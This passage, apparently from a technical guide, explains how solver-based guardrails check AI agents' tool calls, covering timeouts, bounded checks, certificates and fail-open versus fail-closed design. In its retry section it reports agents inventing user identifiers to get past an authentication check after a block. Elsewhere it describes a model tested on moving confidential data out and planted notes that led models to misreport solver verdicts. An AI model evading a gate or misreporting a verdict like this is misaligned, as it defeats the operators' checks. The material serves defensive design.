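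AgentSpec is a rival guardrail that checks calls against rules with triggers and conditions. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, it let the agent break the policy in about a fifth of the cases, but its utility was almost 3 percentage points higher than Agent-C's. Utility counts only tasks in which the agent followed the rules, so the violations can't explain this lead. The gap is one or two tasks out of 50, so it could be due to chance. It could also mean that Agent-C refused some calls that the policy allowed.

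The published figures don't show which, because the paper reports no rate of timeouts or "unknown" answers. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guardrail. The extra 147 seconds include the time to generate new calls after a refusal, but could also include one full two-minute timeout per task.

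## How can a check be made to stop, and what does its answer then mean?

Agent-C stops Z3 after two minutes, which is the simplest way to make a check end. An engineer can also limit the search to a fixed number of steps, require a proof that a simpler program can check, or pass an unsolved question to another tool. All of these checks end, but "no violation found" can be a proof that covers every case, no evidence at all, or something in between.

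### Limits on time and on work

If a solver answers before its time limit, the limit does not change what the answer means. An unsat result after 3 seconds is as good a proof as it would be with no limit. If the time runs out, the engineer learns nothing about the formula. The solver may have been one step from a proof, or there may be a counterexample it had not reached.

A time limit also makes the result depend on the machine. Suppose Z3 takes 110 seconds to answer one of Agent-C's queries on an idle server. It returns sat, and the call runs. When the server is busy, the same query takes 130 seconds, so Agent-C refuses the call, although neither the rules nor the call has changed. An engineer who later repeats the check to investigate may see it pass.

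Z3 and cvc5 can stop after a fixed number of internal operations instead of after a fixed time. With the same query, solver version, settings and random seed, the solver stops at the same point on any machine, so the engineer can reproduce the refusal. A new solver version or a reordered query can still change the result. The operation limit does not fix the waiting time, because the same number of operations takes longer on a slower machine. A service that has to reply to a customer therefore still needs a time limit, but it can make that limit long enough that the solver almost always reaches the operation limit first.

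### Searching a fixed number of steps

A bounded check looks for violations only up to a chosen number of steps. Take a shop that sells a single product for $90. At each step the agent either refunds one return or does something else, and the gate checks each call on its own without looking at the day's total. To search five steps for a breach of the $500 limit, the checker writes out five copies of the step:

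```
spent₀ = 0
spent₁ = spent₀  or  spent₁ = spent₀ + 90
spent₂ = spent₁  or  spent₂ = spent₁ + 90
spent₃ = spent₂  or  spent₃ = spent₂ + 90
spent₄ = spent₃  or  spent₄ = spent₃ + 90
spent₅ = spent₄  or  spent₅ = spent₄ + 90
spent₁ > 500  or  spent₂ > 500  or  ...  or  spent₅ > 500
```

This formula contains only addition and comparison, with no loops or quantifiers, so a solver can always decide it. Five refunds total $450, so the answer is unsat and the checker reports no violation. With a sixth copy, the answer is sat, and the solver returns a trace of six refunds totaling $540.

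The five-step result is still a proof. It covers every run of up to five steps, which random tests could not guarantee, but it gives no information about the sixth step.

CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs, gives assurance of this kind. Its users may have to restrict a program's inputs to a certain size, and the result then holds for all inputs of that size. Tools for agents that spend money use bounds too. In an example from txfence's *Formal Verification*, the question is whether ten agents, making ten transactions each, can reach a cap of 50,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. A "no" would cover those hundred transactions but not any made by an eleventh agent.

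### When a bound is large enough

Sometimes a bounded check settles the question for runs of every length. The easiest case is a system that stops by itself. If the orchestrating program ends every session after 20 calls, a check of 20 steps covers every possible session. But this is enough only for rules that apply to each session separately. The refund limit applies to a whole day, so two sessions of five refunds each would together break it by paying out $900, although neither breaks it alone.

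A bound can also be sufficient because the system has finitely many states. In the $90 shop, the total can be 0, 90, 180, 270, 360 or 450 dollars, and the checker can treat every total above $500 as a seventh state, "over the limit". If a run to that state visits another state twice, removing the steps between the two visits gives a shorter run that still reaches it. The shortest violation therefore visits each state at most once and takes at most six steps, so a bound of six is provably enough for this question, while a bound of five misses the violation.

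A system with *n* states needs a bound of at most *n* − 1 steps, but this is often far more than necessary. The earlier model with refunds of $1 to $200 has 501 totals within the limit and one state for everything above it, which gives a bound of 501 steps. Yet three refunds are enough to reach any of these states, so a check of three steps would be enough. Someone has to show that first, though, and for a complicated system this can take as much work as searching all the states.

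The bounds for the Bernays-Schönfinkel-Ramsey fragment and Cedar's footprint are also sufficient in this sense, but they limit objects instead of steps. No program can compute a sufficient bound for every workflow with two unlimited counters, because searching up to that bound would solve the halting problem. Any step limit an engineer picks for such workflows is therefore a budget.

An invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves, removes the need for a bound. "*spent* never exceeds 500" was one in the earlier proof about the refund gate. In an example from JVerify, a verifier for Java, a loop adds the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the programmer claims that the result is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The programmer supplies two invariants: the counter *i* stays between 0 and *n*, and the running sum is always *i*(*i* + 1)/2. However many times the loop runs, the verifier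 needs the solver to check only three things: that both invariants hold before the loop, that any single pass preserves them, and that they imply the claim when *i* reaches *n*.

Finding the invariant can be difficult, because a true statement does not always work as one. Suppose the $90 shop's gate counts refunds and allows at most five a day. The total then never exceeds $500. But when the solver checks whether a step preserves "*spent* ≤ 500", it can start from *spent* = 480 and *count* = 0. The gate allows a refund, and the total reaches $570. This is a false alarm, because no run leads to a total of $480 with no refunds. If the engineer adds that *spent* always equals 90 times *count* and that *count* is at most 5, the proof succeeds.

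### A hundred calls in an agent skill

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, uses a bounded check as one part of a proof that a skill stays within the capabilities it declares, such as reading files or contacting the network. Three methods work together:

- A static analysis reads each script and estimates every effect it could have. If a script runs generated text as code, the analysis assumes that it could do anything.
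- A typed interface rejects every tool call whose capability is not on the skill's list.
- A bounded search looks for a session in which the effects on the outside world and the log of approved calls do not match.

Under the theorem about the search, if the solver returns unsat at a bound called K_max, no session of up to K_max calls breaks the match between effects and log. Longer sessions depend on a check while the agent runs. The runtime collects calls in a buffer and compares effects with the log each time it empties the buffer. Metere sets K_max to the buffer's capacity, typically about 100 calls, and argues that any violation either fits within the bound or is detected at the next comparison. For long sessions, the method therefore guarantees detection at that comparison rather than proving in advance that no violation will occur.

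The published code cannot search that far. The paper proposes an SMT solver and states that Z3 handles instances of this size in seconds, but the program released with it tries every call sequence in turn. With ten declared capabilities and one symbol for everything else, there are 11⁸ sequences of 8 calls, or about 214 million, which a computer can work through. For 100 calls there are about 10¹⁰⁴. Even with only one declared capability there are 2¹⁰⁰, still far too many to try. A user therefore has to choose a much smaller bound, and then the argument from the buffer's capacity no longer applies.

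Metere's final theorem, that the skill stays within its declared capabilities in every session, also claims slightly more than the proof supports. The paper's definition counts every capability that appears in the trace, including those in calls that the runtime denied. The typed interface can block a call but cannot prevent the agent from requesting it, so an agent that requests an undeclared capability and is refused still violates the definition. The proof does support the more useful claim that no undeclared capability takes effect, as long as the static analysis misses nothing in the scripts.

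Metere lists three gaps that remain even then. The agent can reveal private data in an ordinary chat message, which uses no capability. The outside world can change between the approval of a call and its execution. And an attacker can pressure or trick the person who approves calls.

### Nested data in Google's verifier

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a verifier for policies in the Common Expression Language (CEL) in August 2026. It uses Z3 and is meant for policies that AI agents write or revise. In one example, an agent rewrites a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production:

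```
before:  (is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)
after:   is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

CEL applies "and" (&&) before "or" (||), so the new version allows port 443 outside production as well. The verifier returns Violated with that case as the counterexample. Its other verdicts are Verified and Inconclusive.

Evaluating a CEL policy on a single request always ends, because CEL programs cannot loop forever, as SUSE's *Introduction to CEL* explains. CEL policies are harder to analyze than Cedar policies because CEL can apply a condition to each member of a list. The rule "every item in the order must cost less than $100", which Cedar leaves to the application, is a single expression in CEL. The engine can check the items in one order in turn, but an analysis has to cover orders with any number of items, which generally requires a quantifier.

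Nested lists add a further difficulty. Two lists are equal if they have the same length and their elements are equal at every position. If the elements may be lists, the solver must repeat this comparison at the next level down, and for data of unknown shape the nesting may have no limit. Google therefore lets users set a maximum depth, which keeps the quantifiers from looping and limits the computation.

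Google's announcement does not specify which verdict the verifier returns when a question depends on data below that depth. Suppose the limit is three levels, and two versions of a policy differ only for lists nested four deep. If the verifier ignores data below the limit, it could return Verified even though the policies are not equivalent. If it allows any values there, it might find a difference that cannot occur, so it would have to mark the result Inconclusive. A company can find out which verdict it returns by submitting such a pair of policies. The depth limit should make no difference for rules about ports, amounts and yes-or-no facts, which contain no nested data.

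According to the announcement, a company can add its own functions to CEL, and the verifier may have no model of what they do. For example, a policy might permit a refund if the amount is at most $500 or if *vip(customer)* is true, where *vip* is such a function. When the solver tests whether the policy ever permits more than $500, it can choose a value for *vip*, so it finds a $600 refund to a customer for whom *vip* is true. This is a real violation only if the function ever returns true, so the verifier marks the result Inconclusive instead of Violated. If the policy requires both *vip(customer)* and an amount of at most $500, no refund can exceed $500 whatever *vip* returns, and the verifier can prove this without a model of the function.

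Google promises that every reported violation is real, a property called completeness in policy analysis. A user who relies on a Verified result needs soundness, which means that the verifier misses no violations. Whether the verifier is sound depends on how it handles the depth limit.

### Checking a proof that someone else found

Checking a finished proof always ends, even though searching for one may not, so the two tasks can be separated. Whoever wants permission for an action searches for a proof, for as long as necessary, and attaches it to the request as a certificate. The gate checks the certificate and rejects the action if the certificate is missing or wrong.

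The gate still needs a limit on the size of certificates. No program can compute, for every valid formula of first-order logic, an upper bound on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a second program could decide whether any formula is valid by trying every text up to that length, which is impossible. With any fixed limit, the gate will therefore reject some correct actions because their proofs are too long.

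In *Guardians of the Agents*, computer scientist Erik Meijer proposes this division for AI agents, which would have to prove that their planned actions are safe before carrying them out. He compares this to Java and .NET, which check a program's compiled code before running it. The agent writes its whole plan as a small structured program before it reads any data, so an instruction hidden in an e-mail arrives too late to add a tool call. A policy can then forbid, for example, any plan that puts the contents of fetched e-mails in a message addressed outside the company.

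One of Meijer's examples is a request to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. The agent's tool accepts patterns, and the agent plans the single call delete_file("\*.txt"), which would delete every text file. If the specification requires only that the two files be gone afterwards, this plan satisfies it. Meijer adds a frame condition, a statement of what must stay the same. Here the condition is that the tool deletes the files that match the pattern and leaves all others as they were.

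He writes out this condition only for the tool, but the request needs one as well. Otherwise the plan with the pattern still passes, because it does remove both files. With both conditions in place, the proof for a correct plan is short:

```
request:  foo.txt and bar.txt are gone, and no other file has changed
plan:     delete_file("foo.txt"), then delete_file("bar.txt")

1.  After the first call, foo.txt is gone.
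2.  The first call changed no other file.
3.  After the second call, bar.txt is gone.
4.  The second call changed no other file, so foo.txt is still gone.
5.  By 2 and 4, only foo.txt and bar.txt have changed.
```

Step 4 needs the tool's frame condition to rule out the possibility that the second call restores foo.txt. No such proof exists for the plan with the pattern. A folder that also contains notes.txt is a counterexample, because the plan deletes that file and the request protects it.

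Meijer argues that this approach requires no trust in the AI or in anything it produces. That is true of the plan and the proof, because the gate checks both, but not of the specification if an LLM translates the user's request into logic. If the LLM leaves out "no other file has changed", it gets a valid proof of the wrong statement. Meijer's examples also leave the proving to tools such as CodeQL, Z3 and Dafny instead of showing a proof that an agent wrote. If the gate runs those tools itself, it also has to search for the proof, and it can run out of time as any solver can.

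Some conditions depend on values that are unknown when the agent writes the plan, such as the amount on an invoice the plan has yet to fetch. Meijer suggests checking these conditions at run time. Java similarly checks types before a program starts, but checks each array position when the program uses it.

Metere's skills come with a different kind of certificate. The package includes a signature and the results of the analysis, the type check and the bounded search, but the runtime repeats all three before it accepts the skill. If anything differs, it moves the skill to a lower level of verification. Repeating the checks protects against a dishonest author, but it means the certificate saves the runtime hardly any work, since repeating a search takes about as long as doing it the first time.

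### Passing a hard question to another tool

A solver that runs out of time may be the wrong tool for the question. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries SMT solvers briefly and then turns to Lean. The system verifies control systems, such as those that steer robots and vehicles, rather than agents' permissions, but the paper gives unusually detailed figures on what a second tool adds.

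To show that a system never enters an unsafe region, an LLM proposes a barrier certificate, which is an invariant for continuous motion. In one example, the system starts within 0.6 of the origin of a plane, and the unsafe region is a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The LLM proposes a controller and, as the barrier, the circle of radius 1 around the origin. This leaves four statements to prove:

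1. The controller's commands stay within the permitted range.
2. Every starting point lies inside the circle.
3. Every unsafe point lies outside it.
4. At every point on the circle, the system moves inwards.

An SMT solver gets up to 30 seconds to check each statement that suits it. Any counterexample goes back to the LLM, which can then propose another barrier. The solver dReal can also return "δ-sat", meaning that a slightly loosened version of the query has a solution. If refunds can reach exactly $500 and the query asks for a total above $500, a loosened query might accept $499.99, so δ-sat doesn't show whether the original query has a solution. After a δ-sat result or a timeout, an LLM tries to write a proof in Lean, with up to six attempts in 15 minutes. Lean checks each attempt against the original statement, which the LLM cannot change.

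In the example, the solvers proved the first three statements at once. The fourth contains a cosine, so it falls outside the decidable arithmetic of real numbers with addition and multiplication. Z3 and Yices do not support cosines, and dReal requires a finite range for every variable, which the query lacked. The remaining solver, cvc5, timed out. The LLM's third attempt in Lean succeeded. An engineer might have got an answer from dReal by adding the constraint that both coordinates of a point on the circle lie between −1 and 1, so a timeout can also be a reason to rewrite the query.

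Cao and colleagues tested the system on 105 control problems and verified 81. It verified 57 with SMT solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. The 81 successes involved 296 statements, of which the solvers proved 253. The other 43 went to Lean, 21 of them after a timeout or a δ-sat result, while the rest went there directly.

Raising the SMT solvers' time limit from 30 to 900 seconds per statement let them prove just one more of the 81 successful certificates on their own, 59 instead of 58. The kind of formula mattered much more. The solvers verified the certificates for all 41 systems that use only polynomials, but for just 18 of the 40 that use other functions, such as cosines. Lean alone verified 34 of those 40. On the polynomial systems, it verified 30 of 41 and took more than eight minutes on average, while the solvers took under two seconds.

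LLM2Cert reached no verdict on the remaining 24 problems. These were 14 of the 80 taken from earlier papers and 10 of the 25 that Cao and colleagues extended or built themselves, many of them with more variables. The 24 systems may still be safe, since the LLM may have failed to think of a suitable barrier or to prove that one works. Older methods had verified two of these problems, although some of those methods use looser conditions.

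When a check succeeds by combining two tools, the result is also only as reliable as the weaker tool. Lean's small kernel checks every step of a Lean proof, while LLM2Cert accepts a solver's "unsat" answer without requiring a proof of it. For permission rules, this kind of escalation suits analysis before deployment. On systems with functions such as cosines, LLM2Cert took about four minutes on average to verify a finished certificate, which is too long for a customer waiting for a refund.

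### What "no violation found" means

The table assumes that the formula describes the rules and the system correctly, and that the solver or proof checker has no bugs.

| Method | What "no violation found" means | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit, solver answers unsat | The claim holds in every case the formula covers | Nothing | Usually seconds or less |
| Time limit, no answer | Nothing | Any violation | The full waiting time; the result varies between machines |
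| Counted limit, no answer | Nothing, but an engineer can reproduce it | Any violation | A fixed amount of work; the waiting time varies |
| Bounded check, bound chosen as a budget | No run up to the bound breaks the rule | Violations in longer runs | Can grow exponentially with the bound |
| Bounded check, bound proved sufficient | No run of any length breaks the rule | Nothing | The bound may be too large to search |
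| Invariant | No run of any length breaks the rule | Nothing | Someone has to find the invariant |
| Depth limit on nested data | The claim holds for data down to that depth | Possibly differences in deeper data | Grows with the depth |
| Certificate that the gate checks | The claim holds in every case the formula covers | Nothing | The search may never end; the check grows with the length of the proof |
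| Escalation, every statement proved | The claim holds in every case the formulas cover | Nothing | Seconds for a solver, minutes for Lean |
| Escalation, some statement unresolved | Nothing about the whole claim | Any violation | The full budget of every tool tried |

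## What should an agent system do with each verdict, or with none?

The program that passes an agent's calls to the tools needs a rule for every answer the checker can return, and for when it returns none. If the check on a refund runs out of time, the program can block the refund (failing closed) or allow it (failing open). It can also pass the question to a person or to another verification tool, as LLM2Cert does when it switches from SMT solvers to Lean.

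### Proof of compliance or proof of violation

A company can demand a proof before a call runs, or a proof before the gate blocks it. Take the $320 refund from the first section, but suppose that no record shows whether a manager has approved it. With *permitted* as the formula for the three refund rules, the gate can ask the solver either of these questions:

```
Could it comply?    facts and permitted
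Could it violate?   facts and not permitted
```

The solver returns sat for both "Could it comply?" and "Could it violate?", because the refund complies with the rules if *approved* is true and violates them if it is false. A gate that allows every call that could comply therefore allows the refund, while a gate that allows only calls that could not violate the rules blocks it. If the records show whether the manager approved, every value is fixed, so exactly one of the two formulas is satisfiable and the gates agree.

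A timeout separates the two designs in the same way as a missing fact:

| Situation | The call needs a proof of compliance | The gate blocks only on a proof of violation |
|---|---|---|
| The solver proves that the call complies | Runs | Runs |
| The solver proves that the call breaks a rule | Blocked | Blocked |
| The answer depends on a fact that nobody supplied | Blocked | Runs |
| No verdict, and the call is lawful | Blocked, so lawful work is lost | Runs |
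| No verdict, and the call breaks a rule | Blocked | Runs, so the violation happens |

A system can also mix the designs. Agent-C blocks a call when Z3 gives no verdict, but lets Z3 assume favourable results for tool calls that have not happened yet.

Failing open gives an attacker a reason to make checks slow. If a rule matches file paths against patterns, someone who can influence the path might choose one that the solver can't check in time, and the call would then run unchecked. The same trick would only stop the agent's work if the gate failed closed.

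Blocking an action can itself cause harm. If a bank's agent proposes to freeze a stolen card and the check times out, a gate that fails closed blocks the freeze, and the thief can still use the card.

### What 100 missing verdicts cost

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's agent proposes 10,000 calls a day. The checker decides 9,900 of them correctly and gives no verdict on the other 100. Two of those 100 calls break a rule, but the company does not know which.

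Let *b* be the cost of blocking a lawful call, *v* the cost of a violation, and *r* the cost of having a person review a call. If reviewers always decide correctly, the daily costs are:

```
fail closed:    98b
fail open:       2v
review:        100r
```

Comparing these gives a condition for each choice:

- Failing closed is cheapest if *v* is more than 49*b* and *r* is more than 0.98*b*.
- Failing open is cheapest if *v* is less than both 49*b* and 50*r*.
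- Review is cheapest if *r* is less than both 0.98*b* and 0.02*v*.

With a cost of $5 for each blocked lawful call, each of the three can come out cheapest:

| Cost of a violation | Cost of a review | Fail closed | Fail open | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $3 | $490 | $200 | $300 | Fail open |
| $1,000 | $3 | $490 | $2,000 | $300 | Review |
| $1,000 | $6 | $490 | $2,000 | $600 | Fail closed |

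The cost of review depends heavily on whether reviewers catch the violations. If they miss one of the two in the second row, review costs $300 + $1,000 = $1,300, and failing closed becomes the cheapest choice. Reviewers who see 98 lawful calls for every 2 violations may well start approving everything.

The share of violations can also change once people know the gate's rule. Suppose customers learn to cause timeouts, and undecided violations in the first row rise from 2 to 20. Failing open would cost $2,000 a day instead of $200. Failing closed would still cost $490, and reviewing all 118 undecided calls would cost $354.

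A company can treat different calls differently. If a forbidden refund costs the shop the amount refunded and 2% of undecided refunds are forbidden, letting one run costs 2% of its amount on average. If a review costs $3, letting a refund run is cheaper than reviewing it when the amount is below $150, so the shop could run those and send larger ones to a person. It would still need a daily limit on undecided refunds, because an attacker could split a large refund into small ones. For a tool that can delete the customer database, *v* is so large that failing open makes no sense at any plausible share of violations.

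To use these formulas, the company has to know what share of undecided calls break a rule, and its tools may not reveal this. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some tools in the customer-service benchmarks τ-bench and τ²-bench carry out any well-formed call without raising an error, even if the policy forbids it. A company that fails open can estimate the share by logging its undecided calls and checking them again overnight with a much longer time limit, though this cannot undo a refund.

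### Certify, reject or escalate

*No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) makes failing closed part of an agent's architecture and separates three roles. A generator, usually an LLM, proposes a trace, here a record of the steps the agent intends to take, with its evidence and approvals. A certifier returns a certificate, a rejection or an escalation. An executor runs only traces that have a certificate. Escalation sends the case to a stronger certifier, a human reviewer or an outside body, for example when evidence is incomplete or the action exceeds the certifier's authority.

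Their safety theorem needs two conditions:

```
Execution rule:   if the executor runs a trace, the certifier has certified it.
Soundness:        if the certifier has certified a trace, the policy permits it.
Therefore:        if the executor runs a trace, the policy permits it.
```

The proof does not require completeness, which would mean that the certifier certifies every trace the policy permits. Even a certifier that never issues a certificate satisfies the theorem, because the executor then runs nothing. The certifier may therefore give up on any question that is too hard, and Liu Yanglet and colleagues accept that it may reject or escalate permissible traces for lack of evidence, time or authority. A gate that fails open violates the execution rule, so the theorem does not cover it.

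The price of incompleteness is lawful work that does not run. Liu Yanglet and colleagues call the share of proposed traces that the certifier approves the executable yield, and prove that:

```
yield  =  1
          −  share of proposals that break the policy
          −  share that comply but get no certificate
          +  share that break the policy but get a certificate
```

For a sound certifier, the last term is zero. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 calls in the invented example break a rule, including the 2 undecided ones. If the gate fails closed, the yield is 1 − 0.03 − 0.0098 = 0.9602, or 9,602 calls. If it fails open, and every call that runs counts as certified, the yield is 1 − 0.03 + 0.0002 = 0.9702, or 9,702 calls. The higher yield includes two violations, so a company that judged its gate by yield alone would always prefer to fail open.

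Escalating calls to a reviewer can recover some of the 98 lawful calls without weakening the theorem, but only if the reviewer's approval is sound. If a tired reviewer approves a forbidden refund, the soundness condition fails just as it would with a faulty solver. Liu Yanglet and colleagues therefore want approvals to be checkable evidence and do not let the generator certify its own plan.

Liu Yanglet and colleagues also scale the evidence to the risk. An action with no outside effect needs only a log entry, access to sensitive data needs a certificate covering access, purpose and privacy, and a high-liability action needs a human, outside or regulator-grade review. These levels resemble the different treatment of small and large refunds above, but the scheme has no costs to show where one level should end. They offer it as a framework, not a finished system, so they give no evidence of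 how often a real certifier would have to escalate.

### Checking airline calls with Z3

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) built a gate and measured its effect on an agent's work. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, which has 50 customer-service tasks, 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy.

Before each restricted tool call, an LLM reads the conversation and the call's arguments and fills in the values used in the rules, such as the time of booking. The gate adds these values and the statement that the policy allows this call to the translated policy, then passes everything to Z3. If Z3 returns sat, the call runs. If it returns unsat, the gate blocks the call and sends the agent the statements that contradict one another. The agent may revise its plan up to three times before control returns to the user.

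Translating the policy took four attempts:

1. An LLM wrote the solver's input directly. The result had syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules.
2. The LLM also received Z3's error messages and repaired its text. This gave 50 to 60 lines of valid input that left out many essential rules.
3. The Automated Reasoning tool in Amazon Bedrock produced about 600 lines, which covered about 95% of the policy according to an LLM judge. Many rules were still too weak.
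4. Winston and colleagues added their own instructions to the Bedrock tool and then corrected the output by hand. They used this version in the experiment.

One of the weak rules in the third version allowed a customer to cancel within 24 hours of booking but did not forbid later cancellations:

```
rule:    if booked_within_24h, then may_cancel
facts:   not booked_within_24h
```

Winston and colleagues check whether the call could comply, so the gate adds *may_cancel*. Nothing contradicts it, so Z3 returns sat and the late cancellation goes through. If the gate checked whether the call could violate the policy, it would add *not may_cancel* instead. Z3 would still return sat, but the gate would now block the call. For a booking made 10 hours ago, the rule contradicts *not may_cancel*, so Z3 would return unsat and the cancellation would run. The half-written rule therefore works correctly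 in a gate that requires proof of compliance. The translator would still have to include every ground for cancelling, because the gate would block any cancellation that the policy allows but the rules omit.

The experiment ran each task four times, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer. About half of the agent's write calls (calls that change records) were invalid without the gate, compared with 29% with it. The agent also made fewer correct write calls with the gate, but its overall success rate rose slightly. Results were more consistent too. The rate at which all four runs succeeded was 26% lower than the single-run success rate with the gate, and 40% lower without it.

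Of the write calls that a solver had checked, 29% were still invalid. Winston and colleagues describe the change in terms of precision and recall, so they probably counted a call as invalid if the benchmark did not expect it. Such a call can be a mistake without breaking the policy, for example if it books the wrong flight. Weak rules and wrongly extracted values could explain other cases, but the published results do not separate these causes. Results may be worse for a new policy, because Winston and colleagues repaired some weak rules that they found by running the benchmark.

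They state what the gate does after sat and after unsat but not after "unknown". Either of these programs would fit the description:

```
Program A:   if the answer is sat, run the call; otherwise block it
Program B:   if the answer is unsat, block the call; otherwise run it
```

The two programs differ only when Z3 fails to decide: program A then blocks the action (fails closed), while program B allows it (fails open). Tests in which Z3 always reaches a verdict won't reveal this difference, so an engineer should force a timeout to see which program the system contains. Z3 probably returned "unknown" rarely in this experiment, because each query mostly concerned fixed values, categories and times.

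### Trying again after a block

A refusal with a reason can help an agent find a permitted action, such as a refund to the right card, but it can also lead the agent to look for a way around the gate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, highlights a finding of this kind from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). The guardrail in the latter study intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions on τ-bench, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, agents invented user identifiers to get past the authentication check or found another unsafe route.

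A system can therefore block most unsafe actions and still fail to complete tasks safely. Blocking does not always reduce task success, however. Winston and colleagues found that success rose slightly with their gate, and Agent-C raised the share of tasks that agents completed within the rules. Dantas and colleagues note that the result of Sah and colleagues rests on a single study.

A gate can make evasion harder by looking up identifiers in the company's records instead of accepting them from the agent. It should also give a different message after a timeout than after a proven violation, because an agent told that a lawful refund broke a rule may change a correct call into a wrong one. After a timeout, the gate can request the same action in a simpler form, such as separate calls instead of one plan.

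### A guardrail with a safety proof

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, claim that their gate let no attack succeed and blocked no lawful action in the scenarios they tested. The agent must express each action in a fixed format. A program with no LLM translates the action into logic, and Z3 checks whether it is consistent with the current state and the safety rules. As in the airline experiment, the system runs the action if Z3 returns sat and blocks it if Z3 returns unsat.

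Their theorem is that every state the system reaches obeys the rules. The proof is an induction like the earlier one for the daily refund limit. After an unsat verdict, the system takes no action, so the state remains safe, and after a sat verdict, the action leads to a state that obeys the rules. The sat case holds because the current state and the action fix every value in the next state. If a value were left open, sat would show only that some safe next state was possible.

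The theorem also depends on three assumptions:

- The structured action matches what the system really does, with no side effects outside the model.
- The agent cannot change the rules or the recorded state.
- Every action with an outside effect passes through the gate.

The proof treats sat and unsat as the only possible outcomes, so it does not cover a timeout. It would extend easily to a gate that fails closed on a timeout, since a blocked action leaves the state unchanged, but it would not hold for a gate that fails open.

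One test limits an agent's transfers to 500 a day. The agent may try to split a larger payment into small ones, or to raise the limit, which requires privilege level 10 when the agent has only level 1. The gate keeps a running total and blocks the first transfer that would bring it above 500. It classified every sequence correctly with five language models. A sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs. An LLM used as a judge was right in 43% to 100% of cases, depending on which model proposed the transfers.

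For four of the five models, a simpler rule checker was right only half the time because it examined each transfer alone. This result shows the value of keeping a total more than the value of a solver. When all the numbers are known, comparing the new total with 500 would also stop the split payments.

In a second test, Kimi K2.5 had to move confidential data from an internal network to the public internet. In the sixth of 12 rounds, it read the data, which the rules allowed on the internal network. The gate then marked the session as contaminated and refused every later attempt to switch to the public network. The model eventually gave up.

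Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations, not statistical evidence. Their reported time of 0.44 milliseconds per check covers only the solver, while the 15 seconds for the LLM judge include writing its whole answer. They also acknowledge that the gate proves compliance only with the rules someone has written down, so an agent can exploit any missing rule.

They connect their approach to Gödel's and Turing's theorems, and suggest that a system might turn unsafe actions into contradictions or "undecidable propositions". Their gate uses only contradictions, for which the solver returns unsat. If an unsafe action led to a question the solver could not settle, the solver would time out, and safety would then depend on the timeout, which is the only outcome the proof does not cover.

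### Rules that lost their meaning in translation

Even a proved verdict applies only to the formula the solver received. If that formula is wrong, the checker can correctly report no violation even though the action breaks the policy its author intended, which Dantas and colleagues call false assurance.

They cite a benchmark called Planetarium, in which a model translates descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% had valid syntax, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and planning problems differ from permission rules, so a company cannot use these figures to estimate how many of its own rules are wrong. But they show, as the repair loop in the airline experiment did, that valid syntax is weak evidence of correct meaning.

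A proof can check part of the translation from a policy rule to code. In *interwhen* (2026), an LLM first writes a formal specification of each policy rule, then writes a checker in Lean with a proof that the checker matches the specification. One such checker compares the destination of a refund with the payment source before the agent may cancel an order. The proof rules out programming errors in the checker, but not errors in the specification. If the policy allows refunds to gift cards and the LLM leaves them out of the specification, the proof still succeeds, and the checker rejects refunds that the policy allows.

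No proof can check the specification against the English policy, because the English has no exact meaning. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) describes policies in natural language as inherently ambiguous. Someone who knows the intended rule therefore has to examine the formal one. It helps to give that person concrete cases, such as cancellations 23 and 25 hours after booking, and ask which the gate should allow. In the airline policy, the 25-hour case would have exposed the missing prohibition.

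### Facts that change after the check

A verdict can also be out of date by the time the call runs. Suppose a manager approves a $300 refund to card A, and the agent then changes the destination to card B. If the gate records only that an approval exists, it accepts the altered refund. Liu Yanglet and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a hash of the proposed trace, a short code that almost certainly changes when anything in the trace does. The approval should also have a time window, and the certificate should include the policy version the certifier used.

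Slow checks and human reviews make this problem worse. An agent may propose a $90 refund in the morning, when the day's total is $100, and a reviewer may approve it that afternoon. If the total has reached $450 by then, the refund would break the daily limit, even though the approval was correct for the morning's total. Before running the call, the program should read the total again, repeat the simple comparison and reserve the $90, all in one step, so that simultaneous refunds cannot together exceed the limit.

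A tool can also do something the certificate does not cover. Liu Yanglet and colleagues' second theorem addresses this case, but it adds the condition that what happens must match the certified trace closely enough to remain permissible. If it does not, the executor has to stop, undo the action or escalate before anything irreversible happens. For a bank transfer that may be impossible, because the program can check what the tool did only after the money has left.

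Facts can also be wrong from the start, as the planted approval in the support ticket was. The airline gate has this weakness because an LLM extracts the values from the conversation, and the customer may have given a false booking time.

### A correct answer that the model reports wrongly

An LLM often explains the solver's result to the user, and it can get the result backwards. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) tested this with small formulas. Five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters were given verdicts that Z3 had found and a separate check had confirmed, and had to report them. When no one tried to mislead them, four of the models made no errors, and Llama 3.1 made 4 in 240 trials.

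Huang and Deng then placed misleading text inside the formula or in a note beside it, such as one claiming that the solver had used an outdated version of the formula. The models reported the opposite of the correct conclusion in 61% of 480 trials, and the rate ranged from 28% for Qwen 2.5 to 91% for gpt-oss-20B. A note that contained no instruction misled the models in 71% of its trials, so they were not merely obeying commands.

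In more than half of the wrong answers, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly but then concluded the opposite, as in "the solver reports unsat, but the formula is satisfiable". A monitor that compares only the repeated verdict with the solver's output would miss these errors.

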